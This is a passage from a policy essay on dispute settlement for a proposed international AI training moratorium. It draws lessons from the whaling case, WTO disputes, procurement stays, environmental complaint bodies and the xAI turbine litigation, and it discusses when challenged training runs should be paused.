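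The majority seems right that Japan should have to explain why the programme needed 850 whales, since Japan had designed it and nobody else could say. Owada's case for restraint would be stronger if independent experts had approved the permits, as the Technical Body would have to under the MIRI draft. Judges would then have more reason to trust the original decision than when a government has exempted its own developer.

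### What Japan did next

Japan missed one Antarctic season and then started a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* matches four features of the new plan to the Court's criticisms: a 12-year limit, a review after six years, a fuller explanation of the sample size and a study of non-lethal methods. An expert panel had reviewed the proposal in 2015 and concluded that it still did not show a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan removes whaling from ICJ jurisdiction* (2015).

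Australia could not challenge the new plan in the same court. On 6 October 2015 Japan changed its declaration to exclude disputes about "living resources of the sea", as ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) describes. Japan said such disputes belonged under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own procedures.

Japan then caught 333 whales in each of four seasons, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*. Each catch was 61% below the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch, so the judgment improved Japan's documentation of its research program more clearly than it protected whales. In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention, saying that members who cared only about protecting whales had blocked a return to commercial hunting (Ministry of Foreign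 Affairs of Japan (2018)). It has hunted commercially in its own waters since July 2019 and has stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

The whaling moratorium has survived. A resolution that could have led to renewed commercial whaling failed in October 2026 at a meeting of the commission's 89 member governments (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

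An AI treaty could prevent Japan's second move with its own jurisdiction clause, which a government could escape only by leaving the treaty. Stopping a government from replacing a rejected programme with a slightly different one would be harder, but the treaty could require any replacement to go before the same judges before training started.

### Would a safety research exemption pass the test?

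Suppose the United States could exempt its own laboratories, and exempted the 10^26 FLOP model discussed earlier as safety research. The laboratory says it wants to find out whether a new method for detecting hidden goals works on a very capable model. It also plans to sell access to the model to cover its costs. China sues, and the judges apply the whaling test.

The project would easily count as research, so the case would turn on its design. Japan's mistakes suggest what the judges might ask:

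| Problem with JARPA II | Question for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Japan showed no study of whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing | Would an existing model or a smaller new one do? |
| Unexplained choices kept leading to a target of about 850 | Did the experiment require 10^26 FLOP, or did someone choose that figure first? |
| The aims and targets stayed the same when the catch fell | If the laboratory has dropped half the safety tests, why is it still training a model of the same size? |
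| The programme had no end date | When does the experiment end, and who may use the model afterwards? |
| Two papers came out of about 3,600 dead minke whales | What did the laboratory learn from its earlier exempted runs? |

A good answer to the first two questions might be that the method worked on models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP but missed more hidden goals in the larger one. That would give the laboratory a reason to try a still larger model. A poor answer would be that a competitive commercial model needed 10^26 FLOP. Selling access would not by itself invalidate the exemption, since the Court accepted that Japan could sell whale meat, but the laboratory could not make the model larger to earn more. The last question needs some care, because a laboratory may have good reasons not to publish a method for uncovering dangerous abilities.

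This test suits a court because judges do not have to forecast what the model will be able to do. They only have to decide, with the help of experts, whether the experiment justifies the size of the run. But a run can be reasonable as research and still produce a dangerous model. The judges in the whaling case could concentrate on purpose because nobody claimed that one season's catch would be a catastrophe. For AI, the test would have to be combined with an absolute ceiling or a separate safety assessment.

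China would also need to see the plan. Australia could challenge JARPA II in detail because Japan had to submit its research plan to the Scientific Committee. If a state could keep its reasons for an exemption secret, a challenger would have little evidence to give a judge.

### How the World Trade Organization handles disputes

Every WTO member accepts the organisation's dispute system when it joins, so it cannot later exclude an awkward subject as Japan did. A case goes through these stages:

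1. The complaining state asks for consultations, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. It requests a panel, usually of three people. The accused state can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every member opposes it.
3. The panel reports. Its ruling becomes binding unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, votes to reject it.
4. Three of the seven members of the Appellate Body hear any appeal, on points of law only. They have at most 90 days, a limit they often missed.
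5. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply. If it does not, the winner can ask to withdraw trade benefits worth about as much as the harm, and only a unanimous membership can say no.

Both the United States and China have used the right to block a first panel request, which delays the panel by only a few weeks. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 China blocked the European Union's first request for a panel on Chinese patent licensing, while a panel on India's industrial incentives went ahead at China's second request.

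Reverse consensus protects rulings, but members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers and took too long, and it blocked replacements for those whose terms ended. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. A losing government can now stop a panel's ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the empty court, which lawyers call "appealing into the void."

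In 2026 the United States appealed a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruling in China's favour while blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears such appeals. China had complained in March 2024 about American tax credits for clean energy that favoured domestic products. The WTO set up a panel that September at China's second request (Kenning, 2024, *WTO establishes dispute panel over clean energy tax credits under US IRA*). The panel ruled for China on 30 January 2026 and recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October (ARY News, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*). The United States appealed on 24 February (South Centre, 2026, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*). On the same day it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

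Some WTO members have worked around the problem through an interim arrangement dating from 2020, under which they promise to send appeals to arbitrators instead, with a target of 90 days for a ruling. China and the European Union belong to it, but the United States does not. The arrangement's second award, discussed by the law firm Aceris Law, went against China in 2025 in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits. Van den Bossche (2023), in *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?*, considers the arrangement perhaps the best hope for binding rulings in the coming years, though it only works between governments that have joined.

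Wider reform has stalled. Lari-Williams (2026) writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026 treated dispute settlement as a "footnote". Kanth (2026) reports in *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* that the official who chairs dispute meetings said at a meeting in May that he wanted to restart reform talks. The United States blocked appointments for the 97th time at the same meeting.

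Negotiators of an AI moratorium could avoid this failure with a rule that judges stay in office until replaced. They could also make a panel's ruling binding during an appeal, so that no state gains by appealing to a court with no judges.

### Which forum would the United States and China accept?

The International Court of Justice looks like an unlikely venue for such a challenge. In 1984 it agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States announced in 1985 that it would end its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It lost the case in 1986 and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China's present government has never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. It also refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration that the Philippines started in 2013, and it rejected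 the award.

Both countries have been more willing to litigate over trade. China has won and lost cases at the WTO, and it agreed to binding appeals under the interim arrangement after the United States disabled the WTO's original appeals process. The United States has also brought many WTO cases, but it has long held that a country can decide for itself when national security excuses it from trade rules, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. In the tax credit case, the US Trade Representative's filing, *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025), relied on each member's right to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security.

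That argument would make an AI dispute system unworkable, because either government could call almost any large training run a matter of national security. The treaty would have to say that panels can review such claims. The two governments would probably resist, and they might agree only to a panel that published non-binding findings. Those findings could still help third countries decide whether to support sanctions, or help a government decide whether to take protective action under the MIRI draft.

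If states did accept binding panels, reverse consensus would stop the loser from blocking a ruling even in a Council of two, because a ruling fails only if every member rejects it and the winner would have no reason to. A permanent list of panellists from other countries, agreed before the first dispute, would keep a state that expected to lose from delaying the case by arguing about who should judge it.

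### Training runs are much shorter than lawsuits

Under WTO rules, a case without an appeal should take about a year, but real cases often take longer. The last column below shows how many consecutive three-month training runs a developer could finish during each dispute.

| Dispute | Period measured | Time | Three-month runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling in the Antarctic | Application to judgment | 46 months | 15 |
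| South China Sea arbitration | Start of the case to award | 41 months | 13 |
| American clean energy tax credits | Complaint to panel report | 22 months | 7 |
| European subsidies for Airbus | Complaint to approval of American retaliation | 15 years | 60 |

Japan's whalers went to the Antarctic four more times while Australia's case was pending. The judgment could still affect later hunts, because JARPA II had no end date and Japan expected to continue. A case against a single AI training run would usually be decided long after the run had finished. Such long cases make more sense against standing permissions, such as one for the Chinese carmaker's yearly driving models, or against a government's repeated use of a doubtful definition of safety research. Interim orders can come much faster.

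A panel that reviews single training runs would need to be far quicker. It might decide a case in 30 days if its judges were already in place, it had the developer's file from the first day, and it had only one or two questions to answer. No state-to-state court has regularly decided the merits of technical disputes that quickly.

### What could a court order?

**Revoking the exemption** is the obvious remedy, and the Court used it against Japan. It stops a training run in progress and prevents future runs under the same exemption. It achieves little once training is over unless the exemption also covers use of the model, so drafters should make sure that it does.

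**Deleting the model** comes closest to undoing the harm. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Between rival governments, it would be hard to prove that no copy remains. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A government could therefore obey a deletion order in public and secretly run a copy on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

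**Reducing future allowances** avoids that problem, because inspectors can check new training more easily than they can search for old files. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne over. If the Chinese carmaker used 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the permitted 4 × 10^24, the same formula would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP from China's exemptions the following year. Such a penalty would require national allowances, which the MIRI draft does not have. A government might also decide that one very capable model was worth the penalty, or withdraw from the agreement before the penalty took effect. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target.

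**Sanctions** could follow the WTO model, but WTO arbitrators base the level of retaliation on lost trade. In the Airbus dispute, they let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The risk from an illegal model has no comparable dollar value, so an AI treaty would need a fixed scale, perhaps based on the excess FLOP. The treaty should not let the injured state retaliate in kind, because that would mean a second forbidden training run.

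Trade retaliation also works badly for small countries. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold up to $21 million a year in intellectual property rights from the United States in a dispute over online gambling, but the United States did not change its law to comply. Even large economies can wait years for one another to comply with a ruling. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows that the United States was still filing status reports in June 2026 on a copyright case it had lost in 2000.

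Collective penalties would put more pressure on a government than Brazil could apply by itself. For example, all members could stop selling AI chips to a country until it obeyed a ruling. The MIRI draft denies non-members the right to operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Leaving would therefore harm a country much more than it harmed Japan, whose whalers could continue in their own waters. But the threat would be weaker against the United States or China, because both have large chip industries and other members would find it hard to cut them off.

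## May an approved training run go ahead while a challenge is pending?

Under the MIRI draft, an exempted training run could continue during another state's challenge unless the Technical Body ordered a pause. A treaty could instead make every challenge stop the run automatically, as happens in US government procurement, or let a judge decide case by case. If the run continues, people may copy a dangerous model before the ruling, but automatic stops would let a weak complaint idle thousands of chips. For modest exemptions, a good compromise may be to let training continue up to the ceiling that applies to everyone, then pause it until the ruling.

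### Automatic suspension in US procurement

When a US agency awards a contract, a losing bidder can protest to GAO, the audit office of Congress. A prompt protest automatically stops the work, without the bidder having to prove harm. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that without this rule, the winner could finish much of the contract before the decision, leaving a successful protester with little to gain. A state that challenges a three-month training run has the same problem, because much of the run could be finished before the challenge is decided.

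Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 33.1* (2026), a protest normally stops work on a contract only if the agency receives notice of it within ten days of the award, or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. If notice arrives in time but the contractor has already started, the U.S. Code's *Review of protests; effect on contracts pending decision* requires the agency to order it to stop. GAO has 100 days to decide the protest, or 65 under the express option in the U.S. Code's *Decisions on protests*. GAO (2025) reports that it met the 100-day limit in every protest in fiscal year 2025.

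The agency can override the stay if the head of its contracting office personally finds in writing that the work is in the country's best interests or too urgent to wait. *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (Judge Stark, 2026) describes one disputed override. Life Science Logistics, which ran a warehouse of emergency medical supplies, protested on 20 November 2023 after the government gave the next contract to a competitor. The government overrode the stay 17 days later. The company sued, and within eight days a judge found the override arbitrary, which restored the stay. GAO upheld the protest on 27 February 2024, 99 days after the company filed it.

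The government appealed, arguing that the company should also have had to prove that it faced irreparable harm and that a stay would serve the public. The appeals court disagreed in April 2026. Stark reasoned that agencies could otherwise override a stay for no reason and leave the protester to pass a much harder test. But PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, reports that a judge refused to block an override in a 2026 dispute over temporary facilities for training law enforcement officers, because the protester had not shown that the override was arbitrary and had been slow to sue.

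An AI treaty that copied this system would have to specify who could override a stay. If China could override one by declaring its carmaker's run urgent, the stay would protect nobody. The Technical Body's Director-General would be less partial but would already have approved the exemption, so a panel should be able to review the override within days.

### Suspension only by order

The default is the opposite in lawsuits against EU institutions. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), a lawsuit does not suspend the contested act, though the Court of Justice can order a suspension. The institutions' acts are presumed lawful, and judges suspend them only in exceptional circumstances, according to the law firm CMS.

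An applicant for a suspension must have a plausible case and show urgency, meaning that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable damage. The judge also weighs everyone's interests. The applicant must meet every condition, so the General Court (2025) could refuse Spain's request to suspend an EU measure on coach and bus services because there was no urgency. Judges have recently interpreted the conditions more flexibly, according to *Availability of interim measures before the General Court*. Urgency might be the easiest condition to meet for someone challenging a training run, provided the run would finish before the judgment.

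At the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of EU countries, a party that wants its appeal to suspend a ruling must normally apply in writing with reasons. In cases of extreme urgency, it can apply to a standing judge at any time without formality, according to IPPT's *Rule 223*. A similar standing judge could stop a training run on a Saturday and leave the full argument for the following week.

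Some systems have no interim orders. A WTO panel, for example, cannot suspend a contested trade measure, which normally stays in force until the case ends.

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures, which protect each side's rights until the judgment. It can do so only if it appears to have jurisdiction, the claimed rights are plausible, and there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. Requests for provisional measures take priority over other cases. Australia did not request them in its case against Japan over whaling.

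Australia asked for provisional measures when it sued France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. On 22 June the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australian territory. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, refused to take part and tested again that summer. It was unclear then whether such orders were binding. The Court held that they are in *LaGrand* (2001), a case about a German citizen whom Arizona had executed on the day the Court ordered a delay. Germany had asked for that order only a day earlier, so the Court can act as fast as any training dispute would need, but it could not make Arizona obey. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at the data centre could at least see whether the chips had stopped.

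### What is different about a training run?

Stopping a training run does less physical damage than stopping many other projects. Developers save checkpoints during training, so a run can usually resume from the last one, losing only the work done since then. The developer still pays for the idle chips and gets its model later. It could use the chips for other work in the meantime, such as answering users' questions with an existing model, but it might lose access to them if its booking ran out.

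Letting the run continue is risky because a model gains abilities throughout training, and a developer can often turn a half-trained model into a working one with a short final phase. A state that expected to lose the case could therefore copy a late checkpoint and finish the model in secret.

The length of the dispute matters as much as the rule on suspension. If the United States challenged the Chinese carmaker's run on the first day and the panel took 100 days, automatic suspension would extend the time to a finished model from 90 days to 190. If the panel took 30 days and the run continued in the meantime, only a third of the training would be done when the panel ruled, so a ruling against the carmaker could still prevent the rest.

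### Pauses and emergency changes in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft, on disputes, does not mention suspension, so the carmaker could keep training during the five days China has to answer a complaint and for however long the Council then takes. Article IV requires a state to halt any run it discovers above the limits until the Technical Body approves it, but this presumably does not apply to a run with an exemption.

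The Technical Body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities, or a whole class of runs. Scher and colleagues do not provide for a hearing or set a time limit, so a pause could last longer than a procurement stay. This power would be useful if the driving model started writing good essays. It would be less useful if a whistleblower reported that the carmaker was hiding a second data centre, because the draft ties the pause to what monitoring of the run shows. China could also try to veto the pause.

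Drafters could fix both problems by letting a panel order a pause in training based on evidence from any state. A pause ordered by the Technical Body alone could expire after perhaps 14 days unless the panel extended it.

The Director-General's power to change the FLOP thresholds for 30 days in an emergency is a poor substitute. The carmaker's exemption already lets it exceed the ceiling, so lowering the ceiling might not affect its run. But a cut from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP would put the Boston company's scan reader over the ceiling, since it needs 6 × 10^23 FLOP and has no exemption. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General could make the same change again on day 31.

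### A rule for deciding when to suspend

Whoever decides on a suspension has to act before knowing who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put a judge's choice in a formula that compares the cost of the two possible mistakes, each multiplied by the chance of making it. He presented it as a summary of what courts already did, not as a new legal standard. Adapted to a training run, it says to suspend if

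pH > (1 − p)Cd

Here p is the chance that the challenge is correct, H is the harm a wrongful run would do, C is the daily cost of delay, and d is the number of days of delay. The left side is the expected loss from letting the run continue, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping it. The right side includes the cost of delay only if the challenge is wrong, because a developer isn't entitled to profits from an invalid exemption.

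If the challenge has a 10% chance of being right and a 30-day delay costs $2 million a day, suspending the run has a 90% chance of wasting $60 million, which is an expected loss of $54 million. Letting the run continue has a 10% chance of causing H, the harm that would follow if the challenge is right. Suspension is therefore the better choice only if H is more than $540 million.

A cost of $2 million a day is roughly the rent for 40,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each. At the same price, the carmaker's 520 chips would cost about $25,000 a day, and a stop would make sense if the harm exceeded about $7 million. But idle chips may be the smallest part of the cost. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. If delaying the driving model by a month caused five more road deaths, the harm would have to exceed about $590 million for a stop to make sense.

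The formula also assumes that without a suspension, all the harm would happen before the ruling. That is too pessimistic if the ruling will come when the run is a third complete. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that someone would copy and misuse the unfinished model before the ruling, and that otherwise the ruling could prevent the harm. In the $2 million example, H would then have to exceed $10.8 billion to justify suspending the run immediately.

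Nobody could measure these quantities well, and Posner wrote that they usually cannot be quantified. The formula still helps show which disagreement matters. Two experts who both give the challenge a 10% chance of success may reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the worst outcome is a fraud costing $100 million and the other fears a catastrophe.

### When the possible harm is a catastrophe

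If a wrongly exempted run would cause $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than a year of world output, the formula favours a $60 million suspension whenever the chance that the challenge is right exceeds about one in 1.7 million. If such a run would have only a 1% chance of causing that harm, the expected harm is $1 trillion, and the threshold rises to about one in 17,000.

Almost any complaint would be enough to suspend a run, including one from a government that had not read the file. When the suspension ended, the next complaint would justify another, so the exemption might never permit any training. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger might be content with that, but refusing the exemption in the first place would be more honest.

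Delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. If the run is a safety experiment, and a month's delay raises the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million, the expected cost is $100 million, which is more than the idle chips cost in the earlier example. Estimates of such small probabilities are mostly guesswork, so either side could choose numbers that supported its position.

A minimum showing of merit would require the challenger to produce specific evidence before the run stopped. This requirement is hard to defend from the formula alone, because rejecting every challenge with less than a 5% chance of success would let a run continue despite a 4% chance of a $1 trillion loss, to save $60 million.

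A better defence is that the reviewing body has already considered the risk. If it approved the driving model knowing there was some chance of a mistake, a complaint with no new evidence or argument does not change that chance. If the chance was high enough to justify stopping the run, the body should not have approved it. The panel should therefore ask whether the challenge shows that a mistake is noticeably more likely than the body thought, for example because the developer misdescribed its data. This reasoning depends on the quality of the original review, so if a government exempted its own laboratory without an outside check, the panel should accept a much weaker case from the challenger.

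Short deadlines reduce the cost of each mistake. Cutting the delay from 30 days to five would lower the cost of a wrongful stop from $60 million to $10 million. The level of harm that justifies suspension would also fall, from $540 million to $90 million, so the formula would favour suspending more runs. That may be acceptable if each stop is brief, but the treaty would have to require related complaints to be combined into one case, or challengers could file them one after another. A panel with only five days might also miss a problem in a large training file.

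**Compensation** would make an unsuccessful challenger pay for the delay. In the case Posner decided, the company that obtained the injunction had to post a $5 million bond, which its opponent could claim against if the injunction proved wrong. The chips would still sit idle, but a challenger would have a reason to drop a case it did not believe in. However, few campaign groups could risk $60 million, while a rival government might think a month's delay was worth the money.

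A narrower penalty would apply only to baseless challenges. The 2026 US defence authorisation law requires the Pentagon to create procedures for withholding some payments from an existing contractor that protests to GAO. The contractor can forfeit the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*. The treaty's members could also share the cost of reasonable challenges that fail, since they all benefit from the extra caution. But if a run went ahead and caused a catastrophe, no developer could compensate for the damage.

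These ideas could be combined by setting a deadline, as US procurement does for automatic stays. A state that challenged an exemption with evidence during the objection period would automatically delay the start of training until a panel ruled. The developer would have little training to interrupt, though it might have to reschedule its chip booking. Once training had begun, a challenger would have to ask a duty judge for an order to stop it. This would encourage states to object early but still allow an emergency stop if they learned something new.

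### Can training continue safely in the meantime?

A panel could choose a restriction short of a full stop. The table shows how long the carmaker would wait for its finished model under four arrangements, if the challenge arrived on the first day of the 90-day training run and eventually failed.

| Arrangement | Wait if the panel takes 30 days | Wait if it takes 100 days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
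| Stop completely | 30 days | 100 days | A weak challenge can be expensive |
| Train to 10^24 FLOP, then stop | About 8 days | About 78 days | Someone could copy the unfinished model |
| Train fully but seal the model | None | 10 days | The host government may break the seal |
| Train a smaller model first | 30 days | 100 days | The small model may not predict what the large one can do |

**Stopping at an agreed checkpoint** makes legal sense because the carmaker needs its exemption only for the part of its 4 × 10^24 FLOP run above the 10^24 ceiling. The run would reach that ceiling after about 23 days, and inspectors could then test the model while the panel finished its work. If the model already wrote good essays, the panel would have better evidence than any forecast. If the challenge succeeded, the carmaker would keep a model no larger than the ordinary rules allow, provided the inspectors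 had approved a run of that size.

This arrangement would do almost nothing for the 10^26 FLOP model at an American national laboratory. If that run also took three months, it would pass the ceiling on its first day. Its exemption could instead list several later checkpoints, each with tests the model had to pass before training resumed. Those checkpoints would need to come before the partly trained model became dangerous.

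**Sealing the model** means encrypting its weights, or parameters, so that nobody can use them until the ruling. The developer and the Technical Body could each hold half of the key. This would let the chips keep working, but the model has to be in their memory during training, and a government that controls the data centre might be able to copy it from there. Sealing would also offer little protection if the model were dangerous during training, which is a fear among people worried about superintelligence. It suits disputes about who may use a model better than disputes about whether anyone should create it.

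**Training at reduced scale** could mean using half the chips. In 30 days, the carmaker would complete 15 days' worth of full-scale training, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and could use the other chips for something else. It could also train a separate, smaller model to test the disputed forecast. A driving model trained with 10^24 FLOP might show that the company's web text produced general abilities. If the smaller model lacked those abilities, the panel would still have to judge whether a model trained with four times as much computation would gain them, and the carmaker would have used a quarter of its planned computation on the experiment.

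## Can competitors, scientists and civil society groups complain?

Under the MIRI draft, outsiders could confidentially report suspected cheating, and whistleblowers would get strong legal protection. But no competitor, scientist or campaign group could make the Technical Body reconsider an exemption. Outsiders can do more in some other fields. Members of the public can bring complaints against governments under a European environmental treaty, and people who live near World Bank projects can ask an independent panel to investigate. In the United States, the civil rights group NAACP is suing xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres, and a judge has rejected the exemption xAI relied on. Most of these complaints take much longer than a training run.

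### Tips, answers and reviews

Suppose a scientist in Canada learns that 60% of the Chinese carmaker's training data is web text, and doubts that the result will be only a driving model. If she may only submit information, the Technical Body may ignore it. If she has a right to an answer, the Body must tell her whether it considered the web text and why it approved the run anyway. If she can force a review, a panel must reexamine the exemption.

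Article X of the MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families and close associates. Reports may be anonymous. Governments must prevent retaliation, ignore any non-disclosure agreement that would silence these people, and offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers.

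An engineer who reported that the carmaker had falsified its application would clearly qualify for this protection. The Canadian scientist might not, because a run with a valid exemption breaks no rule. She would have to argue that the run posed a serious risk of human extinction, which Article X also covers.

Article X requires the Technical Body to keep a whistleblower's identity secret, but it also has a rule on sharing everything with the United States and China. Read literally, that rule would send a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese company to Beijing. Leaving out the engineer's name might not protect them if only five people could have known the facts. Negotiators should exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule, as they should exempt checkpoints.

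Only states can request an inspection. A whistleblower can't, but the Council can also consider one based on what the Technical Body's staff have learned from tips. The Technical Body must answer researchers' questions about the limits on research, but not about exemptions. Plan A does not give outsiders a right to an answer either.

### Complaints under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member countries, most of them European, rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and access to courts. Anyone can complain to its Compliance Committee, a group of independent experts, that a government has broken these rules, even if the breach did not harm them personally. The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and considers whether the complainant could have used a national court.

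Complaints began in 2004 and their numbering had reached 230 by 2026, a manageable rate of about ten a year. According to Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, number 230 came from an individual unhappy with how a Scottish council approved an electricity substation. The proposal had drawn 860 objections, but the council's committee heard from only two objectors. Governments can also complain about one another, but they hardly ever do. Romania complained about a Ukrainian canal in 2004, and Lithuania about a Belarusian nuclear plant in 2015.

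The committee is slow even at ten complaints a year. In October 2025, it adopted findings on a 2017 complaint about Britain's Brexit legislation, according to the Council of the EU (2025). In eight years, a developer could complete 32 consecutive three-month training runs. The findings came only weeks before the meeting that member governments hold every four years, and EU officials planned a paper proposing to postpone decisions on some late findings, according to another Council of the EU document.

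The committee makes recommendations, and its findings do not overturn a permit. The member governments then consider the recommendations and have so far always decided by consensus. In 2017 the EU would not endorse a finding against itself, and the matter was put off for four years. The findings have still changed the law. Two environmental groups complained in 2015 that the public could not challenge EU decisions on state aid, and the committee issued its findings in March 2021, according to the Council of the EU. The EU responded with reforms in 2025, as *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes. Britain has been slower, and in February 2026 it had still not fixed problems with the cost of environmental lawsuits that people raised in 2013, according to barristers at No5 Chambers (2026).

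A similar committee for AI would not help against a single training run, but it could usefully rule that a government's definition of "safety research" was too loose, since that definition might apply for years.

The EU's own procedure is faster. An environmental group can ask an EU institution to review one of its decisions if the group is independent, non-profit and at least two years old. Since 2023, other members of the public have been able to ask too, for example if 4,000 people from at least five member countries support the request. The institution normally has 16 weeks to answer with reasons, and the group can then go to court. The EU widened the procedure in 2021, partly because of the finding it had resisted in 2017. But 16 weeks is longer than a three-month training run, and the officials who answer work for the institution that made the decision.

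### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel has three members and reports to the Bank's board instead of its management. Two or more people in a borrowing country can complain that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own policies on matters such as resettlement. They must first raise the problem with Bank staff. If the Panel accepts the complaint, management has to respond, and the board then decides whether to authorise a full investigation.

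The World Bank's Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026 (Inter Press Service, *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, 2026), or about six a year. In fiscal year 2025, it registered six of the eight complaints it processed (Inspection Panel, *Agility and Resilience During Change*). A much smaller share leads to an investigation. After 25 years, the Panel had received 128 requests and was conducting its 36th investigation (Devex, *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*), a rate of about 28%.

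An investigation can affect a project before the investigation ends. In 2023, people living near Ruaha National Park in Tanzania complained about evictions and violence linked to a tourism project. The World Bank suspended payments in April 2024, while its Inspection Panel was still investigating. The board approved management's plan to remedy the harm in April 2025, almost two years after the complaint.

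Other findings have achieved little. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, a separate watchdog for the Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, found that the corporation had broken its own rules over a coal plant in India. The corporation ignored the finding, according to the Inter Press Service article. Local people then sued in *Jam*, the case on the immunity of international organisations, but eventually lost. More recently, management has put 88% of the watchdog's compliance recommendations into its action plans (CAO (2025)), though that figure doesn't show how many have been carried out. For the Inspection Panel's cases, management has had to report on its progress twice a year since 2016, and the Panel publishes the reports (Inspection Panel's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025)).

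The Ombudsman can open an investigation without a complaint, but the Panel cannot. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* points out that this power helps where people are afraid to complain. An AI reviewing body would need it too, because an engineer in an authoritarian country may be willing to pass on a document but not to sign a complaint.

### The turbines behind Grok

xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok chatbot at data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and has installed gas turbines to power them. The Southern Environmental Law Center has contested its permits on behalf of the NAACP and local groups.

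In Memphis, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. By then the company had been running as many as 35 turbines for months, according to *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025). Environmental groups appealed the permit, but the county's air pollution board voted six to one against them in December after a seven-hour hearing, the Tri-State Defender reported.

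In March 2026, Mississippi's Permit Board let xAI build a plant with 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, just across the state line. The groups appealed on 9 April (NAACP (2026)). The same board heard the appeal in November and upheld its own permit, according to Ireland (2026).

The NAACP has done better in a federal court case about an exemption. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its temporary turbines at Southaven needed no permits. The regulator considered them "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026. It counted at least 27 turbines and estimated that they could emit 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

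In June the Trump administration asked to join the NAACP's suit against xAI and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown let the government join but not end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss it, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties.

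A training exemption could go wrong in much the same way. A friendly regulator could classify a general-purpose model as, say, "medical technology", and perhaps no government would want to object. In Mississippi the state had approved the exemption and the federal government opposed the lawsuit, so only private complainants were left to challenge it in court. The NAACP could sue because the Clean Air Act gives citizens that right, and a law implementing a moratorium would need a similar clause. It would also need to provide for much faster court decisions, since Brown's October ruling came more than a year after the first turbines arrived.

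### Should a moratorium let outsiders complain?

The best argument for open complaints is that governments often keep quiet. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, and the Aarhus committee would have had almost no cases if it had relied on governments to bring them. Canada might share its scientist's doubts about the carmaker but say nothing because it wanted a trade deal with China. Outsiders may also notice things that inspectors miss. A competing carmaker would know roughly how much computation a driving model needs, and might be the first to find 4 × 10^24 FLOP suspicious.

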